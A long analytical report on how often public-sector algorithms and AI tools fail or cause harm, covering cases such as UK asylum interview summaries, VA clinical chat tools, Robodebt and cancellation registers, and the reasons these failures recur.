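The Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers the search tool from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on ministers' letters and freedom of information replies, says both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the model is GPT-4, from 2023. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) says no published government document names the model.

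After the rollout, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22%. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, found that the experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. If that is the same sample, the tool produced about 68,000 summaries in those months, and some 15,000 would have failed at the same rate. The department has not published its marking form, so some of the rise from 9% in the pilot may reflect stricter marking. But the specialists who removed bad summaries during the pilot now see almost none of the tool's output. A similar change made HMRC's child benefit pilot a poor guide to its rollout.

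The Home Office defends the tools by saying that trained caseworkers make every decision and use the tools only to help them navigate interview records and policy. Caseworkers can check a summary against the transcript, but the summaries save time by reducing the time spent on the transcript, so more careful checking means a smaller saving. In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, which made checking slower, and 23% of the staff surveyed were not fully confident in them.

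Claimants could help catch mistakes, since they know what they said. Illingworth writes that they may correct the interview record but cannot see the summary, and nobody tells them that AI wrote one. When an MP asked about the tools' error rates in April 2026, the minister described the samples and methods of the 2024 pilots (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). The borders inspectorate has since asked Open Rights Group for more information as it plans next year's inspections, and the Home Office has promised updated evaluations.

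### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and allows their use with patients' information. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of a risk to patients. The office's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

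Inspectors reviewed 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other for use with the chat tools. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA's purpose-built note-taking tool, Ambient AI Scribe, listens to appointments and drafts the record. VA classes it as high-impact, so it needs testing before use, human oversight and continuing monitoring. VA did not apply the same rules to the chat tools, although staff used them for similar work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record.

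VA cannot identify which records staff wrote with AI. Its safety reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and a safety manager might record only what happened to the patient.

The report cites a study from outside VA in which 1.5% of the sentences a model wrote in clinical notes were hallucinations. Of these, 44%, or about one in 150 of all the sentences, were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Omissions were more common, at 3.5%, but a smaller share of them were serious. The rates may differ at VA, where staff write their own prompts, which nobody tests centrally.

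One VA leader described the policy as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level", in line with White House instructions to cut bureaucracy. In practice, each clinician has to catch the errors. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents, then verified its output against the originals. VA agreed to set rules for clinical use, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and add AI to its safety reporting. It aims to do all three by April 2027, 15 months after the first warning.

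### Deloitte's refund in Australia

Generative AI can also reach governments through the advice they buy. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's case, which helped end Robodebt.

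In October 2025, Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used GPT-4o, and it repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. A library catalogue search could have found the false references before publication, whereas checking an asylum summary requires reading the whole transcript.

The table sets out who measured each result.

| Tool | Model or product | Period | Result | Who measured |
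|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's business chatbot | Built on Microsoft's cloud platform | August 2025 | 84.8% to 92.7% accurate | City technology office, recalculated by auditors |
| GOV.UK Chat | Claude | Published March 2026 | 90% accurate | The team that built it |
| Copilot, cross-government trial | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Late 2024 | 26 minutes saved a day | Staff estimates |
| Asylum summaries, pilot | Not published | 2024 | 9% removed as faulty | Home Office specialists |
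| Asylum summaries, rollout | GPT-4o, according to campaigners | April to July 2026 | 45 of 203 failed | Home Office experts |
| Veterans' chat tools | VA GPT and Copilot Chat | 2025 to 2026 | Error rate unknown | Nobody |

### AI agents and measured savings

GDS says it is experimenting with agents that would complete tasks for users as well as answer their questions. Axios reported in November 2025 that the US Internal Revenue Service was deploying Agentforce, a set of AI agents from the software company Salesforce, in several divisions, including the one that hears taxpayers' appeals. Salesforce said the agents could not make final decisions or pay out money. With those limits, the agents are more like the asylum tools than independent caseworkers, and the same questions apply about who checks their summaries.

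The largest savings that governments attribute to AI come from older methods than generative AI. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it to recover $1 billion of cheque fraud in fiscal year 2024. The figure is the Treasury's own, and it doesn't show how much staff would have found without the model. Some GOV.UK Chat testers said that it had saved them from phoning a department, but GDS does not say how many calls were avoided.

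The evaluations above measured the time staff saved or the quality of text that a person would read before anything happened. None examined an agent that acts on a citizen's case. Evaluators of an agent that updates files or sends letters would need to follow a sample of cases to the end, including those nobody complained about, and compare them with similar cases handled by staff. They would also need to count wrong actions the agent or a colleague later reversed, since a claimant may already have lost a payment by then. An agency can make this possible by logging every action and the model version that took it, which VA cannot yet do even for its clinical notes.

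## How often do public sector algorithms fail or cause harm?

There is no sound overall failure rate for public sector algorithms, because nobody has counted the ones governments use and tracked how many fail. Researchers have identified dozens of cancelled systems, and official registers list thousands of systems, but these records cover different places, years and kinds of software. Error rates for individual systems are much more reliable where someone has rechecked a sample of cases.

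### The 61 cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated decision systems that had been paused, cancelled or banned in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. Between February and September 2020, the researchers, from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports, official documents and websites. They note that the list may be incomplete because it contains only cases that were already public and fairly easy to find.

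| Stage reached | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In development or under investigation | 3 | 5% |
| After a pilot or test | 9 | 15% |
| After full use | 31 | 51% |
| Banned in advance | 18 | 30% |

Many of the advance bans concerned police use of facial recognition. A ban on software that an agency never used does not count as a system failure, although some police forces may have tried the technology through outside suppliers before the ban. Excluding the bans leaves 43 systems, of which 31 (72%) had reached full use. Agencies may stop bad systems early more often than these figures suggest, because a project that officials drop at the design stage leaves little for researchers to find.

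Of the 61 systems, 32 were in policing and law, 12 in welfare and benefits, five in child protection and only one in health. These totals partly reflect where campaigners and journalists were looking.

An average of 2.4 recorded factors contributed to each decision. Government doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 decisions, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Officials' own concerns about privacy or bias contributed to 13, and critical government reviews to 12. Outside pressure was especially common for systems already in use. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had drawn critical media coverage.

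Nine of the systems that the team studied in detail had gone into use, including Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS. Based on the start and end years in the study, they lasted two to 11 years, with a median of four. A list of recently launched systems will therefore contain few cancellations, even if many eventually fail.

### What happens before an agency gives up a system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned, including both government systems and private products such as chatbots. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, and 16 were still in use. The researchers found candidates through earlier research, three databases of AI incidents, experts and web searches. They chose cases from a range of fields, each with enough public documents to reconstruct events, and stopped adding cases when new ones produced no new themes.

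All 40 systems were in the set because somebody had campaigned against them, so the 60% figure (24 of 40) reflects only how those campaigns had turned out so far, not how often public sector algorithms fail.

A campaign against a system usually began when people discovered that it existed or had hurt someone. Pittsburgh's police had experimented with crime prediction for over a year before the public learned of it. Critics gathered evidence by testing the software or requesting documents, then publicised their findings and argued with the owner. The owner repaired the system, left it alone or abandoned it, unless a court or regulator forced the decision. These steps often overlapped or repeated.

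The time to abandonment ranged from hours to years, and the researchers give no average. Organisations abandoned consumer products faster than systems they used on people who might not know about them. Oregon's child welfare agency had been piloting a tool for four years, and decided to stop using it two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. Cases that courts or regulators decided took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement.

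Most owners who abandoned a system after using it did not review the decisions it had already influenced. Few published their reasons. The researchers suspect that some had undisclosed motives, such as cost, so the known cases probably overstate the role of campaigns in ending systems.

The two studies also count cancellations differently. Johnson and colleagues treat the policing software PredPol as one system and count it as abandoned if at least one police department dropped it. Redden and colleagues count each public body's decision separately, so 16 agencies that stopped using or banned facial recognition add 16 to the total. If 50 police departments buy a product and five drop it, the cancellation rate is 10% when counting departments and 100% when counting products.

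### How complete are the registers?

Calculating an overall cancellation rate requires the total number of systems that could have been cancelled. The American, British and Dutch registers are the obvious places to look for that number.

US federal agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 AI use cases in their 2025 inventory, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop reports that roughly 9% of the entries, or about 325, were retired.

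That 9% understates how quickly agencies retire systems. OMB's rules count a use as retired if it appeared in the previous year's inventory and the agency has since stopped developing or using it, so the 325 should be compared with the 2024 list. Global Government Forum put that list at 1,757 entries, while *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) reported a 69% rise, which implies about 2,140. On those totals, agencies retired between 15% and 18% of the entries in a year.

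The one-in-six figure measures turnover, not failure. An agency may retire a tool because it has a better one, a contract has ended, or it never finished building the first version. The true rate could be higher or lower, since agencies may remove entries that no longer meet the rules for inclusion. Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 entries by agency and name between 2024 and 2025, so about half of the 2024 list has no clear match in 2025, though some of those uses may continue under another name.

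The inventory has had quality problems from the start. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022, and two of the inventories listed uses that turned out not to be AI. In the 2025 edition, more than 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation lacked some required information about managing risk. The inventory also leaves out AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up in 2025.

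The 445 uses that agencies classed as high-impact are a better denominator for a rate of harm than all 3,611, because a tool that analyses satellite data, for example, is unlikely to cut anyone's benefits. But the inventory covers only federal agencies, so it excludes state and city systems such as Michigan's fraud software, Chicago's list of people at risk of violence and New York's business chatbot.

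Britain's register is much smaller, with 125 records in April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments had met a commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. The commitment did not cover the public bodies attached to departments. The search page for the *Algorithmic transparency records* lists 37 organisations, only nine of them local councils. Yet the British cancellations in the Data Justice Lab's study include a child protection tool in the London borough of Hackney and several councils' systems for checking benefit claims. Readers can filter the register for retired tools.

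The Dutch Algorithm Register covers more organisations. Its *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 descriptions the previous July. It classes 41 as high-risk AI systems and 653 as "impactful" algorithms. About four in ten of the country's 342 municipalities had published nothing. Open State (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, reported that the ministries together had supplied only 4% of the entries at the end of 2024.

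Growth in the Dutch register is therefore weak evidence of growth in use. Members of parliament, worried about the register's progress, asked whether registration should be a legal duty, and the Dutch government (2025) reported back that September. A cancellation rate based on this register would fall each time another municipality published its old systems, even if nobody changed any software.

Individual entries have a status, such as "in use" or "in development", but the dashboard has no total for decommissioned systems. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports that one unnamed municipality had 18 systems in use and two decommissioned, or 10% of the total. Even if those 20 were a random sample of Dutch systems, the true share of decommissioned systems could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

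The gaps in public records are largest in the fields where cancellations have been most common. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) notes that the EU's planned database of high-risk AI will keep systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section closed to the public. Policing and law, together with immigration and border control, account for 36 of the 61 cancelled systems that the Data Justice Lab studied.

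### How the rate changes with the total

Dividing the 31 systems cancelled after use by the 3,393 deployed and piloted American uses and British and Dutch register entries gives a cancellation rate of 0.9%. This calculation is wrong because the cancellations come from more countries than the registers do and date from 2020 or earlier, whereas the register totals are from 2026. Many of the cancelled systems were also local, and some used fixed rules that an AI inventory would leave out.

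A better approach is to admit that two quantities are unknown. Let *N* be the number of systems that had been in use, and *d* the share of cancellations that the researchers found. Then

cancellation rate = 31 / (*d* × *N*).

The table applies this formula to a few assumed values.

| Systems ever used (*N*) | Researchers found every cancellation | Found half | Found one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
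| 500 | 6.2% | 12.4% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3.1% |

The highest rate is 200 times the lowest, though all nine use the same 31 cancellations. Several of the assumptions are defensible. A total of 10,000 systems is reasonable for six parts of the world with tens of thousands of public bodies, and the researchers could easily have missed nine in ten cancellations if agencies seldom announce them. Any single rate depends on the assumptions in its row and column, even when they aren't stated.

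A government could estimate the failure rate of its algorithms by drawing 200 entries at random from a complete register and following each for five years. If 20 failed, the estimate would be 10%, give or take about four percentage points. Investigators would need to define failure in advance and contact agencies about systems that had disappeared from the register.

### Where the 80% claim comes from

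Articles about AI often state that 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. Many cite a 2024 RAND report, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed*, by James Ryseff and colleagues. The report introduces the figure with the words "by some estimates", and RAND did not measure it. Its research consisted of interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects go wrong, which can identify common causes but cannot establish how often projects fail.

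In a 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article, Iavor Bojinov of Harvard Business School wrote that some estimates put the failure rate of AI projects as high as 80%, almost double that of corporate IT projects a decade earlier. One likely source of that figure is a 2018 forecast by the research firm Gartner that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would deliver "erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. Gartner made this prediction before most of the projects existed, but later writers presented similar numbers as measured failure rates.

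None of these sources sampled government systems. Business writing may count a project as failed if it was never deployed or did not make money. Robodebt reached hundreds of thousands of people, so it would have passed the first test. The 80% figure may be roughly right for some definition of failure, but it is not evidence about public sector algorithms.

### Biases in both directions

Public records make harm look more common than it is because they focus on failures. Parliament ordered no inquiry into Britain's automatic energy rebates, for example, and no database lists benefit systems that paid the right amount on time. Researchers then study the best-documented scandals, so the same few, such as Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair, appear in many collections. This repetition may lead readers to overestimate the number of such schemes.

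Unreported failures lower the apparent failure rate. People who lose money because of a wrong score may not know that a score existed, and many never appeal. Agencies have little reason to announce that they dropped a tool that did not work. They may also lack the means to notice harm. The veterans' health service, for example, had a safety reporting system with no category for AI. Some harm takes years to surface, so systems launched in 2025 and 2026 will look safer now than in 2030.

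Cancellation is a poor measure of harm, because harmful systems can stay in use and others can be abandoned before they are ever used. When Johnson and colleagues wrote, Spain's interior ministry was still using a tool that scores the danger facing victims of domestic violence, although it had underestimated the danger in some cases and left women without the protection they needed. Missouri published its plan for an algorithm to allocate home care before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate the effect on 1,200 patients, and the state abandoned the plan.

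Which bias is larger depends on the outcome. Disasters on the scale of Robodebt are hard to hide for long in a country with a free press, so the list of very large ones up to about 2020 is probably fairly complete. Small harms are probably badly undercounted, because a few hundred wrong decisions by a county office would rarely lead to national news coverage or a court case.

### Errors under ordinary administration

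Officials also make mistakes without algorithms, so a system that makes errors may still be better than the process it replaced. The American food stamp programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, has one of the best measures of such errors. Each month states sample cases, and reviewers recalculate what each household should have received. Federal staff then recheck some of the results. In 2026, the US Department of Agriculture reported a payment error rate of about 11%.

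This figure adds underpayments to overpayments instead of subtracting them, and it excludes differences below a small threshold. It is a share of the money paid, not of households. It includes claimants' honest mistakes as well as staff errors, but it doesn't measure fraud. In the previous year's rate of 10.93%, overpayments made up 9.26 percentage points and underpayments 1.67. States calculate benefits with software, so the figure doesn't measure human error alone.

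The 11% is therefore hard to compare with the error rates of algorithms. Michigan's 93% was a share of fraud findings, which all took something away from claimants, whereas most of the food stamp error gave households too much money. Mistaken denials and suspensions would be a closer comparison, but the food stamp programme measures those separately from its payment error rate. Overpayments can still hurt people later if the state asks for the money back.

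A fair test would compare the new system with the old one on the same task and the same kind of error, as Amsterdam did. More than half of its caseworkers' investigations had found nothing wrong, so a model with 50% precision would have been no worse than current practice. The British asylum pilot compared decisions made with and without AI summaries, but it did not measure how often caseworkers made errors when they read transcripts themselves.

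An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose that staff in a benefits office wrongly refuse 3,000 of 100,000 claims a year, for scattered reasons, and that new software wrongly refuses only 2,000. If all 2,000 claims come from seasonal workers whose income the rules miscalculate, the same people will be refused again next year, and appealing to an officer who applies the same rules will not help them.

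### What is known about each outcome

The evidence is strongest for cost, although the overrun figures are for IT in general, and weakest for harm. The American inventory gives a usable rate of turnover but not the reasons for it. The collections of cases explain why systems were cancelled, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Failure rates can be measured wherever someone checks a system's outputs against a correct answer. They range from about 10% of GOV.UK Chat's answers to 22% of the asylum summaries that Home Office experts examined. No average across systems exists, and one would mean little given this variation.

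The records can establish a minimum number of people harmed, but not the share of systems that cause harm. Authorities wrongly pursued roughly half a million people in total under Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefit scheme. If there were 2,000 comparable systems, these three would be 0.15% of them, but the number of people hurt would be the same. Harm may therefore have a heavy tail, like cost, with a few systems causing most of it, but too few cases have been measured to test this.

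| Outcome | Best supported statement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun | About 40% of IT projects exceed their cost estimates, and about one in ten more than doubles them | High for IT in general, low for AI |
| Cancellation | American federal agencies retired about one in six listed AI uses in a year, for unrecorded reasons | Moderate for turnover, very low for failure |
| Malfunction | Error rates vary widely between systems and change with each new version | High for the few systems with independent checks, none overall |
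| Harm | A few schemes wrongly pursued about half a million people | High that large harm happens, very low on how often |

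## Why do the same failures recur?

Most of the failures described so far had several causes, and few began in a machine-learning model. Officials underestimated costs, automated rules that were already unlawful or harsh, or relied on data that measured the wrong thing. Some then made citizens disprove the results, removed the staff who could have noticed mistakes, or came to depend on one supplier. Each of these explanations fits only some of the cases.

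### Optimism and deliberate understatement

Optimism bias is an unintentional tendency to expect plans to go well. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate distortion of a forecast, usually to win approval, and Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, calls it lying. Both produce low cost estimates, so an overrun alone can't show which one caused it.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) used data from 258 transport projects to examine whether low estimates came from honest mistakes or lying. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%. The researchers argued that honest mistakes would produce overestimates as well as underestimates, and that forecasters would learn from them over time. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, but said they had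 not conclusively proved it.

The inference is weak because honest optimism also pushes every estimate the same way. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo also questioned the argument's assumption that experts learn from past overruns. Flyvbjerg recounts that he and Kahneman later agreed that both optimism and deception play a part, with deception likely to dominate when stakes and political pressure are high. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, reject both the 2002 study's methods and its division of the causes into delusion and deception.

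Interviews give more direct evidence. In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), people who had worked on British transport schemes describe planners who knew the real costs but withheld them to secure funding. Analysts in British government departments told the National Audit Office that they felt pressure to supply supportive forecasts, though over half of those surveyed also blamed poor data. The National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) also lists complexity and weak independent challenge as causes.

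Canada's Phoenix pay system shows how officials can hide a rising cost. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes a plan to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees. When costs seemed likely to rise, the responsible department removed or deferred important functions. According to a summary from NIK, Poland's state audit office, the department chose not to ask the Treasury Board for more money or tell it about the cuts. Executives also cancelled a pilot. Phoenix then failed to pay tens of thousands of employees correctly on time, and it cost more than the system it replaced. Comparing the budget with the final cost would have missed much of this, because the department had cut functions to stay within budget.

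About 60% of government and company IT projects meet their cost estimates, which is the main evidence against deliberate understatement of costs as a general explanation. If officials routinely lied about IT costs, most projects would overrun, as transport projects do. Faults that spread between connected components better explain why a few projects overrun enormously. But most of the IT projects sampled were small, and Flyvbjerg expects deception mainly in large ones. The veterans' health record programme is large enough to fit his explanation, and its estimates rose steeply, but the audits don't show that anyone lied about them.

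### Rules that were wrong before automation

In Robodebt, the most damaging misstatement to ministers was about the law. Better software would not have made income averaging lawful, relaxed the Dutch all-or-nothing rule or stopped Michigan from treating a failure to respond as fraud.

Automation still made a difference. Australian staff had averaged incomes for years without a national scandal before Robodebt automated the practice. Bad law also can't explain the child benefit case, because the residence rule was the same in HMRC's pilot and its rollout.

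### Poor proxies and the burden of proof

A proxy is a measurable substitute for something officials cannot measure. HMRC used flight records as a proxy for living abroad, and England's exam regulator used a school's past results as a proxy for what its current students could achieve. Administrators cannot avoid using proxies, so the harm depends on how far a proxy differs from what it represents and what officials do when the two don't match.

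Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and HMRC all made citizens resolve the cases their systems flagged. This also hides errors, because when innocent people give up, their cases count as correct findings. Officials then have little reason to look for the fault.

Shifting the burden of proof does more damage in some cases than in others. Like the rollout, HMRC's pilot stopped payments and demanded evidence, but a smaller share of its suspensions affected eligible families. England's grading model harmed some students without requiring them to prove anything.

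### Lost staff and single suppliers

HMRC replaced experienced staff with temporary ones and moved a check they found difficult. The Home Office stopped having specialists read every asylum summary. In Canada, the Phoenix project centralised pay work that nearly half of the departments had done for themselves. According to testimony published on openparliament.ca, executives ignored obvious signs that the new pay centre in Miramichi was not ready.

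Experienced staff can do little about a fault they cannot see or have no power to correct. Clinicians in Spokane did not know that the software had misdirected their orders, and experienced Dutch officials enforced the all-or-nothing rule for years.

Dependence on one supplier probably does more to raise the price of a system than to cause its faults. It weakens a government's bargaining position once the software is in use, and VA's higher ceiling on the Oracle contract is the clearest example. Its link to faults is less clear, because the US military bought the same product and finished its rollout, while England's National Programme for IT fell short despite using several suppliers.

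### The argument against predictive optimisation

A more sweeping explanation blames a whole class of systems. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, define predictive optimisation as the use of machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, followed by a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use for defendants, is an example. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

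1. Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A system that exercises power over people must at least keep those promises to be legitimate.
2. Seven flaws undermine the promises.
3. The flaws come from steps that every developer takes, so a redesign can't remove them without losing what made the method attractive.
4. The flaws appear in practice. The researchers examined eight consequential systems and found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in each.
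5. Governments should therefore presume that such a system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

Five of the flaws mainly affect accuracy. A prediction of who is at risk doesn't identify who would benefit from help. For example, tutoring won't keep a student in college if they are leaving because their family is moving. The model may predict a poor proxy, such as arrests instead of crimes. It may also be used on a population unlike the one it was trained on. One American pretrial tool is used in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, which leads courts to detain too many people. Some outcomes are hard to predict. Finally, people change their behaviour to get a better score.

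The fairness flaw is mathematical. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot equalise the share of reoffenders it catches, the share of its flags that are correct and the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. If 200 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend and 100 of 1,000 in another, a tool might catch half of the reoffenders in each group and be right in half of its flags in each. It would then wrongly flag 100 of the 800 non-reoffenders in the first group (12.5%) but only 50 of the 900 in the second (5.6%). The seventh flaw reduces efficiency, because proper explanations and appeals require the staff time that the system was supposed to save.

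The fourth premise shows that the flaws exist, but not how large they are. For life insurance, there is only partial evidence for each flaw. Judges and simple rules also rely on proxies and make unequal errors, so the conclusion requires comparing algorithms with them. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (Johnson and Zhang, 2022) examines what method of choosing people an algorithm would replace. Many American programmes give priority to broad categories of people, and Johnson and Zhang argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the drawbacks of this. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. They suggest simpler formulas, partial lotteries and public rules, such as offering scarce Covid-19 vaccines to older people first.

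A randomised trial gives the reply some support. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 reports of possible child maltreatment in an American county. For a random set of families, teams deciding whom to investigate could see a score predicting the child's removal into foster care within two years. Foster care is the kind of proxy that Wang and colleagues criticise. Even so, giving teams the score reduced children's injury-related hospital admissions by 21%, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

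The teams did not simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it helped them think about recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that people using the tool did better than the score would have done alone. The trial could not test this directly, because letting the software decide was legally and practically infeasible. Gaps in harm between racial and income groups narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. The trial therefore weakens the objection to giving experienced staff a flawed score, but it supports leaving the decision to them.

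The public may also hear more about a model's mistakes than its benefits. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) gives the example of a new parole algorithm replacing an old one. If the new algorithm recommends releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, reporters can check that the old one would have recommended against it, but nobody sees the crimes the new one prevented. Running both side by side would make more of the differences visible.

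Even if the argument is right, it explains only some of these failures. Robodebt, Michigan's fraud software and Phoenix used no machine learning, and a benefit fraud score estimates whether a claim is already wrong, which is arguably not a future outcome. Wang and colleagues reasonably cite the Dutch scandal as a failure of contestability, since parents struggled to challenge the findings. But the paper attributes the false accusations to the algorithm, while the law and debt recovery caused most of the financial harm.

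### Why organisations drop AI systems

The reasons given for abandoning a system vary with who reports them. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, sorted the reasons found in earlier literature into six groups. They then applied these groups to 91 cases of abandonment among the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. They also applied them to a survey in which practitioners described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned.

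A case can have several reasons. Where two figures appear, the study's text and its summary table disagree.

| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Practitioner survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Objections from users, experts or the public | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Data, modelling and performance problems | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisation and priorities | 3 or 10 | 9 |
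| Cost, time and expertise | 4 | 9 |

Ethical concerns contributed to 89% of the database cases but 18% of the survey cases. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often ethical concerns end AI projects in general. The database collects controversies, and 85% of its abandoned systems had already gone into use, so ethical complaints were very likely to dominate. The survey is tiny, its respondents were volunteers, and few of their cases came from government.

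The survey shows reasons for failure that rarely reach the press. The developers of an abandoned chatbot for public assistance applications worried about misinformation, but they also had changing priorities, no clear definition of success and few users in the pilot. In Italy, the database records that the builders of an algorithm for assigning teachers to schools lacked the expertise to make it testable. Most survey respondents described no formal process for deciding whether to build a system.

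### Where the fault lay

The table applies the six explanations to ten cases. A dash means the evidence discussed so far does not establish that cause, though it may have been present.

| Case | Low costs or inflated savings | Unlawful or harsh rule | Poor proxy | Burden on citizen | Staff checks lost | One supplier | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Law |
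| Unemployment fraud, Michigan | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Agency's rules |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – | Law and debt recovery |
| Exam grades, England | – | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | Model |
| Child benefit, UK | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Data and management |
| Veterans' health records, US | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | Management and software |
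| Phoenix pay, Canada | Yes | – | – | – | Partly | – | Management |
| Shooting risk list, Chicago | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Model and its use |
| Welfare model, Amsterdam | – | – | – | – | – | – | Training data |
| Asylum summaries, UK | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Model and management |

The most widespread causes are poor proxies and the loss of staff checks, each present at least partly in six cases. Poor proxies caused trouble in Australia, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, in systems ranging from fixed rules to learned scores. Staff checks were also lost with generative AI. Overstated savings or underestimated costs appear in four countries. Dependence on one supplier is clear only at the VA, perhaps because fewer of the other records cover contracts.

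The model or its training data was a main fault in four of the ten cases: England's grades, Chicago's list, Amsterdam's welfare model and the asylum summaries. In Robodebt, Michigan and the Netherlands, the main fault was in the rules. The VA system had serious software faults, but managers also extended it without an independent test.

The table includes only cases that went wrong in some way, so it cannot show how often a cause leads to failure. A poor proxy, for example, does not always lead to failure, since the county in the child protection trial used one and children did better.

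## Which checks caught the problems, and which missed them?

Several early checks found the fault but could not stop the project. Checks that could stop a project, such as court cases, mostly came after people had lost money. Amsterdam's pilot found the fault and stopped the project in time because the city had decided beforehand what result it would accept.

| Check | Case | Timing | Result | Power to stop the system |
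|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | Robodebt, 2014 | Before launch | Officials went ahead | None |
| Pre-launch testing | Veterans' health records, 2022 | Before launch | No serious findings left open, then serious faults in use | Yes |
| Data-sharing board | HMRC child benefit, 2025 | Before the rollout | Approved a process that HMRC had already decided to change | Yes, over the data |
| Bias test on real applicants | Amsterdam's welfare model | During the pilot | City scrapped the model | Yes |
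| Inspectorate's bias review | Swedish parental benefit model, 2018 | In use | Agency rejected the finding and kept the model until 2025 | None |
| National audit | Veterans' health records, from 2020 | During the rollout | 4 of 18 recommendations in place by August 2026 | None |
| Journalism | Oregon's child welfare tool | During a long pilot | Agency decided within two weeks to stop | None, formally |
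| Court case | Robodebt, 2019 | Four years after launch | Government stopped raising averaged debts | Yes |

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong. A lawyer or reviewer who quietly ends a bad project leaves little public record, so the table probably understates what early checks achieve.

### Stage gates and Britain's smaller portfolio

Stage-gate reviewers check a project's cost, schedule and readiness. Officials can satisfy a cost review by cutting functions, as they did to keep Canada's Phoenix pay project within budget. A review of Robodebt's budget would not have revealed that the debts were unlawful. Confidence ratings have also given little warning of closures, since most of the British projects that closed early in 2025-26 did not have a red rating.

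Since 1 April 2026 far fewer British projects have faced central review. NISTA's *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities* sets out the new entry rules. A project must support a top government priority, have a whole-life cost above £1 billion and be among those that would benefit most from central support. About 80 qualify, compared with 189 at the end of March. (The announcement puts the earlier total at "over 200", which probably reflects an older count.)

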